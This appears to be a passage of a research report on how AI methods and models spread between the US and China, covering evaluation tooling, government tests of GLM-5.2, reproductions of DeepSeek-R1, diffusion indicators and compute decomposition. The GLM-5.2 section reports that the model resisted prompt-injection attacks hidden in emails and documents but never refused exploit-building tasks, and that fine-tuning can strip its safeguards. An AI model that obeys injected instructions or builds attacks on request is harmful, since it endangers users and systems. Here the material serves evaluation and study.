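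With Inspect, a tester can define a multi-step task, give the model tools, score the result and keep a full log. A second institute can then run the same test on another model. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. When Inspect had about 50 contributors, UK AISI reported that they included other countries' safety institutes and frontier laboratories. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

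Chinese researchers also use Inspect. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 Chinese, American and French models. It ran its general tests of tool use on Inspect and other general tests, such as mathematics and coding, on the Chinese platform OpenCompass. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines" for intolerable risks, but most crossed its "yellow line", or early-warning threshold, for persuasion and manipulation.

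The laboratory's February 2026 update focused on newer models and harder tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 simulated computer systems to measure whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own. Some systems had one vulnerable machine, some mixed vulnerable machines with safe ones, some required a chain of attacks, and three had up-to-date firewalls. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190.

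The report contradicts itself on whether any model got past a firewall. According to the text, none did. In the results table, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 each succeeded against one of the three defended systems, and their total scores include these successes. A government therefore could not tell from the report whether AI can defeat a working defence.

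Beijing, like Shanghai, is a Chinese centre for this work. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present another set of safety tests, developed mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

### How the US government tested GLM-5.2

CAISI also uses Inspect. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a Chinese open-weight model, used Inspect's standard program for letting a model act in steps. Shanghai AI Laboratory had used the same program in its 2025 tests of tool use. The two institutions set different limits on how long a model could work, so their scores still aren't directly comparable.

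Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, CAISI was able to download it from Hugging Face and run it on its own cloud servers, so the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, never received the secret PortBench questions. CAISI had to send its questions to the American models through online services, which made it harder to keep the test secret from their developers.

The testers took several steps to avoid underrating the Chinese model. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced its published scores on two benchmarks. They also used Z.ai's instructions for mathematics questions; scores were 5–10% lower without them. They switched off the American models' external safety filters during the capability tests so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

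| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs (held out) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
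| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

To summarise such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its final scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time.

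GLM-5.2's overall rating was about the same as that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In the table, GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but is far behind in hacking and rewriting programs, so a different mix of benchmarks would have given a different rating. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

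The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a software attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through hidden instructions in emails, calendars or documents.

Governments may also test for things that few other countries would consider safety issues. In a December evaluation, CAISI (2025) measured how often models agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Another government could run the same questions on the same software and disagree about which answers were a problem.

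CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only by varying the text sent to the model. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, so the results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it. Z.ai has since helped write a more demanding standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. It recommends that developers try to remove a model's safeguards before release and measure what the altered model can do. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then opened its online service more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

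## How the flow across borders is measured

Few developers name their sources as fully as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, so researchers measure the overall flow of AI knowledge across borders by counting traces such as citations and copies of code. Each kind of trace measures "spread" in a different sense.

A citation count doesn't show whether a laboratory that cites a method has also tried it or used it in a product. In 2025, Meta's researchers compared three Chinese reinforcement-learning methods and recommended CISPO, but Meta hasn't said whether it trains its commercial models that way. Counting citations would suggest that all three methods had spread to Meta, though the company may use only one of them in a product, or none.

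The table matches five common indicators to these meanings. A fork is a copy of a code repository that a programmer makes in their own GitHub account.

| Indicator | Closest meaning | What it overcounts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Known | Critical or routine references | Companies that don't publish; methods too familiar to cite |
| Mentions of a model | Known, sometimes tried | Passing references; words with another meaning | Models that the authors used but didn't name |
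| Forks | Tried | Copies that nobody runs | Ordinary downloads of the code; activity on Chinese sites such as Gitee |
| Downloads of weights | Tried | Repeat downloads, including automatic ones | Copies shared inside a company |
| Patents | Used, or meant for use | Inventions that never reach a product | Methods kept secret |

Download totals are a poor guide to the number of users, because one automated system can download the same file many times. They still produce the most impressive figures. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, passed 700 million downloads in January 2026, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

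### Forks around US policy decisions

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026) used forks to study whether Chinese programmers turned to open models when the United States tightened its restrictions. They looked at four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the export-control announcements of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted weekly forks of language-model repositories in the five weeks around each event and compared the counts with that of the week just before the event. They used repositories for other software as a comparison group.

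Forks rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the series associated with China, or about one extra weekly fork for every seven repositories. In the American series, they rose by 0.012, or about one for every 83. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted computing power.

This association doesn't show that the restrictions caused the increase. Nobody can observe what Chinese programmers would have done in those weeks without the restrictions. Comparing their forks with those of American programmers and with forks of other software removes influences that affected everyone equally, but not other events that drew Chinese programmers to language models at the same time. For example, DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 announcement, which could have increased forks by itself.

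A bigger problem is that the team identified Chinese activity by time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which hour 17 is around noon or one o'clock in New York. If the team kept those times, it counted a New Yorker's fork at ten in the morning as Chinese, along with nearly every fork made during the working day in Europe and India.

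Jin and colleagues also report that, after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in research on saving computing power, such as compressing models. They compared numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's research. China's total AI output was growing faster, so it would probably have gained in this area even if its researchers' interests had stayed the same.

The team's explanation is still plausible, because a company that could lose access to foreign chips and services has good reason to want models it can run and change itself. But the fork data are weak evidence of how much the restrictions contributed.

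### Naming a model and using it

Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for five families of open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Researchers in China and the United States mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries mentioned models from the other country but modestly favored those from their own.

An abstract often doesn't show whether the authors ran a model or only discussed it. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, therefore searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles and found possible model names in 339,787. Trained classifiers then removed false matches (the word "solar" usually refers to energy, not to the model SOLAR), papers that only mentioned a model, and statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing. About half the papers remained, so counting names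 alone would have roughly doubled the apparent use.

Dunivin then looked at papers that used only one family of models, since their authors had to choose. The table gives the estimated share of these papers that used each type of open-weight model in 2026, adjusted for research field and date.

| Institution of first or last author | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
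| In China | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

In 2023, Chinese models' shares were only 2.2% in papers from Chinese institutions and 0.3% in papers from elsewhere. Chinese models have since spread quickly abroad, but they are still about four times as common in papers from Chinese institutions. Those institutions don't seem to prefer open weights in general, since they used other countries' open-weight models slightly less than researchers elsewhere did. The exact levels are uncertain because many papers, especially those that used open-weight models, lacked information about the authors' institutions.

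This finding is compatible with the similar rates that Jin and colleagues report. Researchers who compare many models tend to include Qwen regardless of where they work. In 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the papers that used several model families, almost as many as OpenAI's GPT models (64.6%). Location matters much more when researchers choose Qwen as their only model, which is a bigger commitment.

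American models have spread to China in the same way. WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. According to The Deep View, the analysis found that Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that more than 60 papers with American authors used Qwen. Turning these counts into rates would require each country's total number of papers.

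Training a model further is another sign of use, and it takes more effort than forking a repository. On one Hugging Face leaderboard, Jin and colleagues found 207 models derived from a Qwen model with three billion weights and 55 from a Llama model of the same size. For a pair with seven and eight billion weights, they found 33 derived from Qwen and 287 from Llama. Counting derived models at only one size could therefore misidentify the more popular family.

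All these counts measure the spread of finished models better than the spread of methods, since a biologist can sort documents with Qwen without knowing how Alibaba trained it.

### What patents reveal

Patents offer some evidence of commercial use. Jin and colleagues found that American patents and patent applications often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that legal review and political caution discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate how much American businesses use those models.

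Publication delay could explain part of the pattern. American patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so one filed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 would have appeared around July 2026. Patents that mention ChatGPT or the first Llama had about two more years to appear.

Patents also cite earlier patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used these citations to measure how much inventors in each country build on the other's work. They trained a classifier to recognise AI patents and found 876,668 American ones granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. China's stock of patents grew very quickly, so its inventions would have attracted more citations even if foreign interest in each one had stayed the same. The team therefore calculated a relative rate. For Chinese patents that cite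 American ones, it is:

p = (citations to US patents / US patents available) / (citations to Chinese patents / Chinese patents available)

Suppose three million American patents and two million Chinese patents are available to cite, and Chinese AI patents cite the American ones 300 times and the Chinese ones 400 times. That is one citation per 10,000 American patents and two per 10,000 Chinese patents, so p, the ratio of the first rate to the second, is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean no preference for either country.

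The relative rate rose in both directions after 2005, and Fang and colleagues found little sign that the two countries were separating technologically. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents cited American technology more intensively, while American AI patents cited Chinese technology less intensively. Up to 2023, Chinese AI inventors seem to have relied more on American work than American AI inventors did on Chinese work.

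The Chinese rate could also rise if China grants many patents that nobody cites. These patents lower the citation rate for Chinese patents and so raise p, even if Chinese inventors cite American work no more than before. The American rate is more convincing evidence of growing ties, because extra uncited Chinese patents would lower it. Patent examiners also add citations, so an inventor may never have seen a cited patent. The data end before DeepSeek published GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which spread through papers and code.

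### Publication shares and joint papers

Many comparisons of national strength in AI begin with the number of papers. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, estimates that China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. Hung divides credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French counts as four-sixths of a paper for the United States. The 2025 figures are provisional, and the underlying database lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI papers.

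A country can publish many papers that few people abroad use, so citations measure influence better than the number of papers does. Hung finds that China has recently led in highly cited AI papers too, but many of those citations may come from within China. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) compared how often scientists cite work from their own country with what the sizes of the countries would predict. China had the largest home bias of any major country. After adjusting for it, Qiu and colleagues ranked China fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

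That ranking covers science in general, and AI could differ. The same economists studied chemistry in more detail in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022). Chinese articles received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did. After controlling for quality, Qiu and colleagues still found a gap of 28%. A study of cross-border flow should therefore count foreign citations separately, since total citations can rise without anyone abroad reading more Chinese work.

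Joint papers are direct evidence of contact, and co-authors can pass on know-how that they leave out of the paper. According to Georgetown University data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. About 3% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that WIRED analyzed involved institutions from both countries. The conference accepted 5,290 papers, according to KrASIA, so around 150 were joint.

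Collaboration between two countries can appear to grow or shrink depending on which country's papers form the denominator. Suppose joint papers rise from 100 to 120 a year while American output stays at 1,000 papers and Chinese output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The joint share of American papers rises from 10% to 12%, but the joint share of Chinese papers falls from 10% to 6%. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found this kind of difference in AI papers up to 2021. American researchers increasingly worked with Chinese colleagues, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States had declined slightly since 2017.

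### Political tension and citations

Politics can change whom researchers cite. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied science and engineering before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to deteriorate. They compared the changes with those in control groups to separate the effect of political tension from the general growth of Chinese science. After 2016, scientists in China cited American research less, especially recent and frontier work. American citations of Chinese research did not change on average.

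This seems to conflict with the rising patent citations, but Flynn and colleagues studied papers in many fields, and AI may be an exception. Scientists may also have stopped citing work they still used. Researchers in China who had previously relied on American science published about as much as before. They may have found good substitutes or kept reading American papers without citing them, and citation data can't distinguish between the two.

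Fear of being associated with China may also have reduced citations of Chinese research in the United States. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese scientists there cited less research from China, and many reported being afraid. Because citations are public, a scientist under suspicion can use an idea without citing its source.

### A foreign method in a closed product

Suppose engineers at an American company read DeepSeek's paper on multi-head latent attention, write their own version and build it into a closed model, and the company publishes nothing about it. The method has spread, and paying customers depend on it, but none of the five indicators would show this. The company has no paper that could cite or mention the method, and its engineers did not need to fork DeepSeek's code or download its weights. The company also has little reason to seek a patent on a method that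 someone else has already published.

Hidden borrowing in closed products skews comparisons between the United States and China, because more of the leading Chinese models have open weights. Researchers should record borrowing in closed products as missing data instead of zero. Papers by a company's staff can narrow the uncertainty by showing which foreign methods they know or have tested. Researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models that are almost absent from American patents. This pattern fits widespread hidden use, but it fits equally well if the companies tested the models and rejected them. An engineer's account or documents from a lawsuit could settle the question for one company, but wouldn't give a national total.

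## What happens when outsiders rebuild a system from its publications

Recoverability is how far a competent outsider can reproduce a stated result from public material, within a stated time and budget. Citations and downloads show that people abroad noticed a piece of work, but not whether they could have built it themselves. The choice of result matters most, because people can mean very different things when they say outsiders have "reproduced" a system. One example is DeepSeek's R1, which many teams tried to copy in early 2025.

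| Target | What counts as success | How far outsiders got with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the method to work at all | Some model clearly improves | Several teams did, some with models of only three billion weights |
| Match a published score | The same result on the same test, from the same starting model | A Chinese team did, with a model of 32 billion weights, in about two months |
| Rebuild the whole system | A model with the original's size and range of abilities | The early reproductions all used much smaller models |
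| Reach today's frontier | A model as good as the best one at the time the work ends | Rebuilding R1 is no longer enough, because better models have replaced it |

What outsiders can rebuild also depends on their budget. A team that downloaded DeepSeek's base model could turn it into R1 for roughly the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for that stage of training, if everything worked the first time. Training the base model as well would cost about another $5.6 million.

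### How DAPO matched DeepSeek's score

DeepSeek also tried R1-Zero's training on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. Outsiders could download the same starting model and try to match that score. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Plain GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek had published, raised the model's score from near zero to 30%, still 17 points below DeepSeek's result.

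It then added changes one at a time and reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The paper counts four techniques because it groups the two changes about overlong answers as one.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
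| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |

The training program cut off answers at 20,480 tokens. A cut-off answer had no final result, so the grader marked it wrong even if the reasoning was sound, which gave the model a confusing signal. The team first left these answers out of the update. It later added a penalty that started at 16,384 tokens and grew steadily to −1 at the limit. A correct answer normally earned a reward of 1, but one with 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earned 0.5.

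Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which gives rare tokens slightly more room to become common. With the old limit, the model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to learn from, because it learns by comparing answers.

Plain GRPO also gives a model little penalty for rambling. The Singapore team behind Dr. GRPO found the same flaw. DAPO gives every token equal weight, so an answer with 9,000 tokens counts nine times as much as one with 1,000. This change added only one point, but Yu and colleagues found it made training more stable.

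The largest single gain came from replacing questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, since the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more questions, so more of each batch is wasted. The program therefore kept drawing questions until it had a full batch of 512 that each had both right and wrong answers.

The gain from each change is less certain than the total gain, because the team added the changes in only one order, and a change that came last might have helped less if it had come first. The final lead over DeepSeek is also small, about one problem in the contest, although the team reduced the role of luck by testing the model on the full set 32 times.

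Matching the score did not reveal DeepSeek's recipe. Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 preprint had left out critical details, but they could only look for their own settings that worked. DeepSeek later published the clipping value for one stage of R1's training, which was 10, compared with 0.28 in DAPO. The models and stages differ, but it seems unlikely that the two teams had solved the problem in the same way.

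The DAPO researchers worked mostly in China, so their success isn't itself a case of knowledge crossing a border. But they cite the same preprint that readers everywhere had, and they released their code and 17,000 practice problems, which laboratories abroad could use. They rewrote the problems so every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one that asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

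### What DeepSeek had not disclosed

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the reproductions that had appeared by May 2025. DeepSeek had published its algorithm and the general form of its rewards, but not the training data or the detailed settings for the worked examples and the reinforcement learning. It had also said little about how it made R1's small "distilled" versions, which were Qwen and Llama models trained on 800,000 unpublished examples. The largest reproduction in the survey's tables had 72 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion.

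Outsiders could replace much of the missing data. The survey lists sets of practice problems for reinforcement learning, each with more than 100,000 problems, from Tencent in China, Microsoft in the United States and the University of Tübingen in Germany. DeepSeek later reported that R1's own practice set had about 88,000. However, the number of problems is a poor guide to their quality, and many of the public mathematics sets draw on the same older collections.

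To copy the distilled versions, teams downloaded R1 and used it to write new examples. The table gives the resulting AIME 2024 scores for two sizes of Qwen model.

| Project | Training examples | 32 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| Light-R1 | About 80,000 | 73.0 | – |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
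| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | – |
| Open-R1 | 94,000 | – | 36.7 |

Two teams matched DeepSeek with the larger model, but the best of these projects was almost 19 points behind with the smaller one. Each team reported its own scores, and most started from a different version of Qwen than DeepSeek did, so small differences in score mean little. Light-R1's result is more convincing than most because its report is one of only two in the survey to describe a proper check for test questions in the training data.

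These teams relied on R1's answers as well as DeepSeek's paper. The DAPO team trained its model without R1's answers, so its work is the better test of what readers can do with a paper and a base model.

### Rebuilding without a published method

OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1 when it announced the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. The essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after the announcement.

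OpenAI had been working on the method for much longer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that an early version called Q* existed by November 2023, ten months before the release. If his dates are right, OpenAI gained more time by hiding the result than by hiding the method after announcing the result.

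An announcement that an idea works helps competitors interpret their own failed experiments. Suppose a team gives an idea a 10% chance of being sound, and expects even a sound idea to fail in four out of five attempts because of bad settings or faulty code. After five failures, the team should lower its estimate to 3.5%, and it will probably work on something else. If a competitor has already shown that the idea works, the team knows that the same failures came from its settings or code. It then has good reason to continue, because it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it.

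AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind in London, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. DeepMind showed the program's results in 2020, months before publishing the method, but outsiders had a few hints about how it worked. They knew that a single network predicted the shape from a comparison of related proteins, that it used attention, and that its final part would give the same shape however the protein was turned. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the training objectives or the other training methods.

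Within seven months, a small academic team led from the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a program similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. These numbers are approximate because Epoch AI read them from a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that the academics used about half as much training compute, which could explain part of the gap. DeepMind published its full method in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

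Both cases show that outsiders can rebuild a system from hints, but not how often they succeed, because teams that tried to copy o1 and failed had little reason to write about it.

### Know-how and where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written accounts alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The practical knowledge they gained through this contact is called know-how.

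*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. Some decisions missing from a paper are visible in the code of related papers, and others are conventions that a reader can learn by comparing many programs. The rest become clear only when someone runs the program. Yu and colleagues, for example, tracked the length and variety of their model's answers to see whether a run was going wrong. They also found that the final reward on practice problems was often a poor guide to scores on new ones.

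By this definition, outsiders can eventually recover the missing knowledge without meeting anyone, if they have enough code to read and enough chips for trial runs. AI may be easier to copy than lasers because engineers can send each other the program itself. But trial runs of a frontier model are very expensive, so someone who has already seen a large run fail can save a new employer a lot of money.

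Few of DeepSeek's researchers appear to have gained this experience at American laboratories. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one. Of those 49, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. Google was the only frontier AI developer among the American institutions.

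A core group of 31 people worked on all five papers. Half of the 28 with available records had spent time outside China, but only eight had been in the United States. Researchers with American experience had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for everyone in the study. American training may therefore have mattered more than the number of people with it suggests, though stronger researchers may also have been more likely to go abroad.

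The counts, which come from the research database OpenAlex, are rough. The American employers include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, which suggests that OpenAlex may have confused some DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name. Such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the share of authors who trained entirely in China could be higher than the reported 55%. OpenAlex could also miss jobs that didn't lead to publications, which would make the true share lower.

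Zegart and Johnston argue that the United States trains Chinese AI researchers but fails to keep them. Their Hoover study can't support this as a general claim, because it covered only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers. Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Hoover study is better evidence that a Chinese company could build a near-frontier model mostly with people it found at home.

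### How much the leading laboratories keep secret

Important methods unknown outside the leading laboratories would make frontier models much harder to rebuild, but Shlegeris doubts that there are many. He guessed that a well-informed safety researcher who joined a frontier company would learn about as much as they would by seeing two and a half months into the future. He thinks the companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data.

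He mentions exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text before DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive about how it trained o1. Both methods are now widely known, and he suspects fewer such secrets exist today.

There are good reasons not to apply his estimate directly to a laboratory abroad. He regularly talks to researchers at the frontier companies and hears their gossip, which an engineer in Hangzhou or Paris may not. He was also asking about information that helps make AI safe. He considers developers' secret data mixtures unimportant for that purpose, but they would matter a great deal to a team rebuilding a model. He adds in a footnote that developers probably trained open-weight models partly on the outputs of other models. If so, the open-weight models' scores would make their developers'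 methods look closer to the frontier than they are.

Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies keep their leading models to themselves for months before releasing them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but did not intend to release it for months. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to hold back more of their best models as these become useful for AI research, since selling access would help competitors do the same research.

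This is mostly compatible with Shlegeris's view, because they are discussing secret models rather than the secret methods he has in mind. A company with more chips and better data could train a better model with methods that everyone knows. The two views differ mainly on timing. Shlegeris thinks competition now makes companies release models quickly, though he too expects longer delays if one company gets far ahead.

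Hidden models make the frontier harder to reach even if there are no secret methods. An outsider who matches the best public model may still be months behind the best one in existence. Competitors responded to o1 after it was announced, but they can't respond to a breakthrough they haven't heard about. Even a team that learned every detail on release day would need time to train its own model, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example, while the leaders kept working.

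### Whether AI agents can rebuild research from papers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing and running code. If agents could turn any paper into a working system, a laboratory with few experienced engineers could copy methods much faster.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the authors' code. The OpenAI team divided the work into 8,316 small requirements that a grader could check. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agents received clarifications from the papers' authors, so the test did not measure how well they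 could reproduce the work from the papers alone.

Newer models score higher, but some published scores are hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but that score could be from an easier version of the test that checks the code without running it. On that version, o1 had already scored 43.4% in 2025.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Each agent had to reproduce one important number from each paper, using whatever its authors had released.

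| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Code seems to help a great deal, but the three groups contain different papers, so some of the difference may come from how hard the experiments were. Each group has only about 33 papers, so a single success changes its rate by three percentage points. The team tested no agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models might have done better. The strongest agent overall was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model.

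People have done much better than agents at reproducing papers without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) this way. That project covered different papers and was a sustained effort rather than one attempt at each, so the gap between people and agents may be smaller than it looks.

RECLAIM's tasks are also far smaller than rebuilding a frontier model. It allows at most 96 chip-hours per paper, while the reinforcement learning and later stages for R1 took about 147,000. Even so, the agents weren't short of computing time, as failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

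Better training could reduce such mistakes. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent from the company Inherent that directs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its programmer. Each task allowed an hour and a seventh of a chip to recreate one missing figure from a paper, often by running a smaller version of the experiment. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers that it had not trained on. Its average lead was modest, at 8% and 6% respectively, and Inherent designed the tasks and the automatic grader. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the grader had put it ahead. Inherent made Faraday by training Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO.

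## How much of the leaders' advantage is secret method and how much is computing power

A laboratory that rebuilds a leader's method from papers still needs the chips to run it at full size. If the leading models are better mainly because of secret methods, published research leaves out the most valuable part. If they are better mainly because of computing power, an outsider could know every method and still fall behind. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to measure the two separately in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

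### How to divide a score into four parts

The MIT team collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, it needed a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and an estimate of the training compute. It calculated training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. It then fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

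Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms divide up the score:

- β log₁₀(C) is the part that comes from training compute, C. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would get about 69% right with ten times the compute.
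- δ depends only on when the model came out. It stands for progress that the whole field shared.
- ν depends only on who made the model. This is the developer's own advantage, or "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model, such as the effect of tuning it for a special purpose.

Dividing δ or ν by β converts it into an amount of compute. Shared progress added 0.692 between the first and last of the study's three periods. Dividing that by β, which is 0.789, gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

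The same conversion puts DeepSeek's advantage at 2.3 times and Microsoft's and Nvidia's at about 61 times. These figures compare each company with small developers outside the team's list of major companies, not with OpenAI or Google. The widest differences were among makers of smaller models. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for release date.

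### Why compute dominates at the frontier

The best model in the study's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues used the equation to divide up the improvement.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
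| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. In a separate calculation, the team attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's score to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. It summarises compute's share as 80–90% for frontier models.
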